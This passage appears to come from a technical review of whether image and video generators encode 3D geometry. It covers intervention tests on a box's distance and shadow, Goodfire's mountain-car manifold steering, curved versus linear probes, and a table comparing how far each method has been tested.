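| | 60 cm box at 3 m | 60 cm box at 4 m | 45 cm box at 3 m |
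|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the front | 100 pixels | 75 pixels | 75 pixels |
| Bottom edge of the front | Row 506 | Row 443.5 | Row 506 |
| Lowest visible point of the pole | Row 381 | Row 453 | Row 408 |
| Front outer corner of the shadow | Column 406, row 506 | Column 360, row 429 | Column 360, row 506 |

A change in size alone therefore wouldn't be enough. The last two boxes have fronts of the same width, so a generator that merely drew a smaller box would pass a test of size alone. It might draw the box smaller because distant things in photographs tend to be small, without relating the box to the floor, the pole or the lamp.

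The shadow is the hardest part to get right. The lamp is 2.4 metres up and the top of the box is at 0.6 metres, so a top corner's shadow lies 2.4/(2.4 − 0.6) = 1.33 times as far from the spot under the lamp as the corner does. When the box moves back 1 metre, the corner's shadow moves back 1.33 metres. A generator that moved the box and shadow together by 1 metre, as a single cut-out, would put the shadow corner at column 368.5, row 443.5, about 17 pixels from the right place.

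The edit must not include the result being tested for, as it did when Chen and colleagues shrank an object's outline while making it more distant. Here the experimenter changes only the distance. Whether the box's size or its outline should then stay constant depends on how the generator stores the box. If it stores the box as an object with a size, the box should shrink in the picture. If it stores a separate depth for each location, the edited region might keep its outline, and a front 100 pixels wide at 4 metres corresponds to a box 80 cm wide. The experimenter has to choose a prediction before looking at the result.

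Controls matter as much as the edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit's effect to be distinguishable from the effects of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. A random edit of the same size shouldn't move the box back, while an edit meant to move it half a metre should make it about 86 pixels wide. The rest of the room should stay where it is.

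An experimenter could render the room so that the true starting scene is known, then use an inversion method to find starting noise from which the generator should reproduce that rendering. Ding did this with the red and blue balls, then identified the direction of each new picture by finding the most similar rendering of the same scene. This avoids relying on a depth network to judge the result, but it works only if the generator can reproduce the original rendering.

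If the size, floor contact, pole and shadow all came out right, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the geometry. However, the edit might only make the half-finished picture show a smaller, higher box, and the denoiser might then add a suitable shadow based on the flat pictures it was trained on. This explanation would be less likely if the shadow also came out right with a lamp standing on the floor, an uncommon arrangement that throws shadows up the walls.

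### Goodfire's mountain car

Researchers associated with Goodfire ran a much simpler version of this test on a small network they trained themselves (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*). Their data came from mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb a hill. The simulator records the car's true position in every frame.

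The network predicts the next frame from the current one and an action: push left, push right or do nothing. An encoder reduces each 128 × 128 frame to 64 numbers. A recurrent layer combines these with the action and its memory of earlier frames, and a decoder produces the change to add to the current frame.

Wurgaft and colleagues collected encodings from 100 runs, divided the car's range of positions into 100 sections, and averaged the encodings in each. The averages lay along a curve in the 64-dimensional encoding space, with neighbouring positions next to each other, and the researchers fitted a smooth line through them. To test whether this curve represented position, they changed the encoding in small steps from the one for position −0.4 to the one for 0.4 and looked at the resulting frames. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the steps followed the curve, but when they followed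 a straight line between the same endpoints, it became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

A linear probe had read the position well, with an R² of about 0.95, so an accurate linear readout doesn't guarantee that editing along a straight line will work. If the experimenters had tried only straight-line edits, they might have concluded that the network didn't use position in an orderly way.

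Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presents the smooth movement as confirmation that the network represents position along the curve. The evidence supports this, but some of the measurements are less independent than they look. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.996 between distances along the curve and distances in the network's "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, they calculate this behaviour from how close an encoding lies to the average encodings on the curve, not from the predicted picture, so the close match is partly a result of the method.

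Goodfire's interactive demonstration illustrates the curve well but is poor evidence about the network's output. The paper describes its frames as decoded, but according to a caption on the demonstration, the displayed frames are blends of the 20 nearest neighbours. Such a blend looks blurred whenever an encoding lies far from any real one, regardless of what the network would have produced.

The true state is known, so the labels didn't have to come from a depth network, which removes one source of doubt. But the car moves in a flat side view with no distance from the camera, occlusion or shadow, so the experiment tests a way of editing rather than 3D geometry.

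No equivalent study seems to exist for an image generator trained from scratch on synthetic 3D rooms. The closest experiments use known scenes, but with generators that had already been trained on other images or video. Ding's edits failed to turn the view. Kneifl and colleagues had more success with a simpler property. Adding a probe's direction to a video generator's activations could make a ball roll the opposite way. They fitted that probe to full-resolution activations, without averaging over locations. The result shows that simulated scenes can yield edits that work on a large generator, but reversing a ball's motion doesn't require much 3D structure.

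### Geometry along curves and across dimensions

The mountain-car result has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a network stores position as an angle θ on a half circle, using two numbers:

(cos θ, sin θ), with θ from 0° to 180°

The first number falls from 1 to −1 as θ grows. If all angles are equally common, a linear readout from that number alone explains 98.6% of the variation in θ (R² = 0.986). The encoding is a half circle, but an R² this high could lead someone to think it is a straight line.

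The difference shows up when you edit the encoding. A straight line from 0° to 180° passes through (0, 0), which doesn't encode any angle. The midpoint between the encodings of 0° and 120° is (0.25, 0.43), which points towards 60° but is only half as long as a normal encoding. Later layers have never received such values, so they may well produce a garbled picture. An edit that follows the circle passes through the normal encoding of each angle along the way.

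A linear probe for the raw angle fails when the angle covers a full circle, because a weighted sum can't jump from 359° to 0°. Ding's readouts instead predict the angle's cosine and sine and calculate the viewing direction from them. Someone who probed only for the raw angle might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't encode the viewing direction.

Curvature doesn't explain why Ding's edits failed, though, because setting a new direction within the plane already follows the circle. The edits may have failed because they left out much of what changes with the camera. The plane explained 71% of the variation in the difference between the two balls' activations, but a plane fitted to one ball alone explained only 5%.

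Geometry can also need more than one direction even when it isn't curved. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a method that divides activations into blocks of several directions that switch on together. A sparse autoencoder looks for single directions instead, and can split one connected concept into many features that seem unrelated. The blocks had up to 16 dimensions, but a typical concept in DINOv3 used two to four. In SDXL, moving within one block changed how a generated pretzel was twisted.

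Fel and colleagues find this unsurprising, since pictures are projections of a 3D world. They may be right, but the number of dimensions isn't evidence of 3D structure, because a pretzel's shape and browning vary in several ways in flat pictures too. The box's distance, size and orientation might occupy one block, so changing a single direction in that block could alter a mixture of the three.

The information may also be spread over layers. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, generated two pictures in parallel and, for each layer in turn, copied that layer's activations from the second into the first. Some layers mainly changed the structure, others the content or the surface colours. The positions of these layers differed between models, and no single layer determined the whole picture. Editing one layer can therefore have little effect, because other layers restore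 the original layout.

The box edit may fail at the layer with the best probe even if the generator uses distance. According to Kneifl and colleagues, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* found that the layers where a property is easiest to read aren't necessarily the ones that most influence the output. An experimenter would have to try the edit at several layers, separately and together, before treating failure as evidence that the generator doesn't use distance.

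### Which methods have faced which tests

The table covers the main methods. "None" means nobody has reported such a test. A dash means the test doesn't apply to the method, for example because it never reads the generator's activations.

| Method | Re-rendering | Untrained or input-only comparison | Control task or shuffled labels | Inconsistent input | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN2Shape | Passed, but fitted to match | Partly passed: a weaker GAN gave worse shapes | – | Returned one face from views that changed identity | None |
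| DreamFusion | – | Passed: CLIP guidance gave unrecognisable shapes | – | None | None |
| Depth probe, Chen and colleagues | None | Passed | None | None | Passed for layout, unclear for distance |
| Viewing-direction readouts, Ding | – | Passed | Passed | None | Failed to turn the view |
| Marigold | – | – | – | None | – |
| Video readout, Huang and colleagues | None | None | None | None | None |
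| Lyra and FLAT | Roughly passed, but trained to match | – | – | None | – |
| Latent Bridge | None | – | – | None, but the original VGGT built dense shapes from unrelated photographs | – |
| SAM 3D | Often misaligned | – | – | None | – |
| *Thinking in Blender* | Rough match from one view | – | – | None | – |
| Simulated motion, Kneifl and colleagues | – | Passed | Passed | None | Passed for rolling direction |
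| Mountain car, Wurgaft and colleagues | – | None | None | None | Passed along the curve, failed along a straight line |
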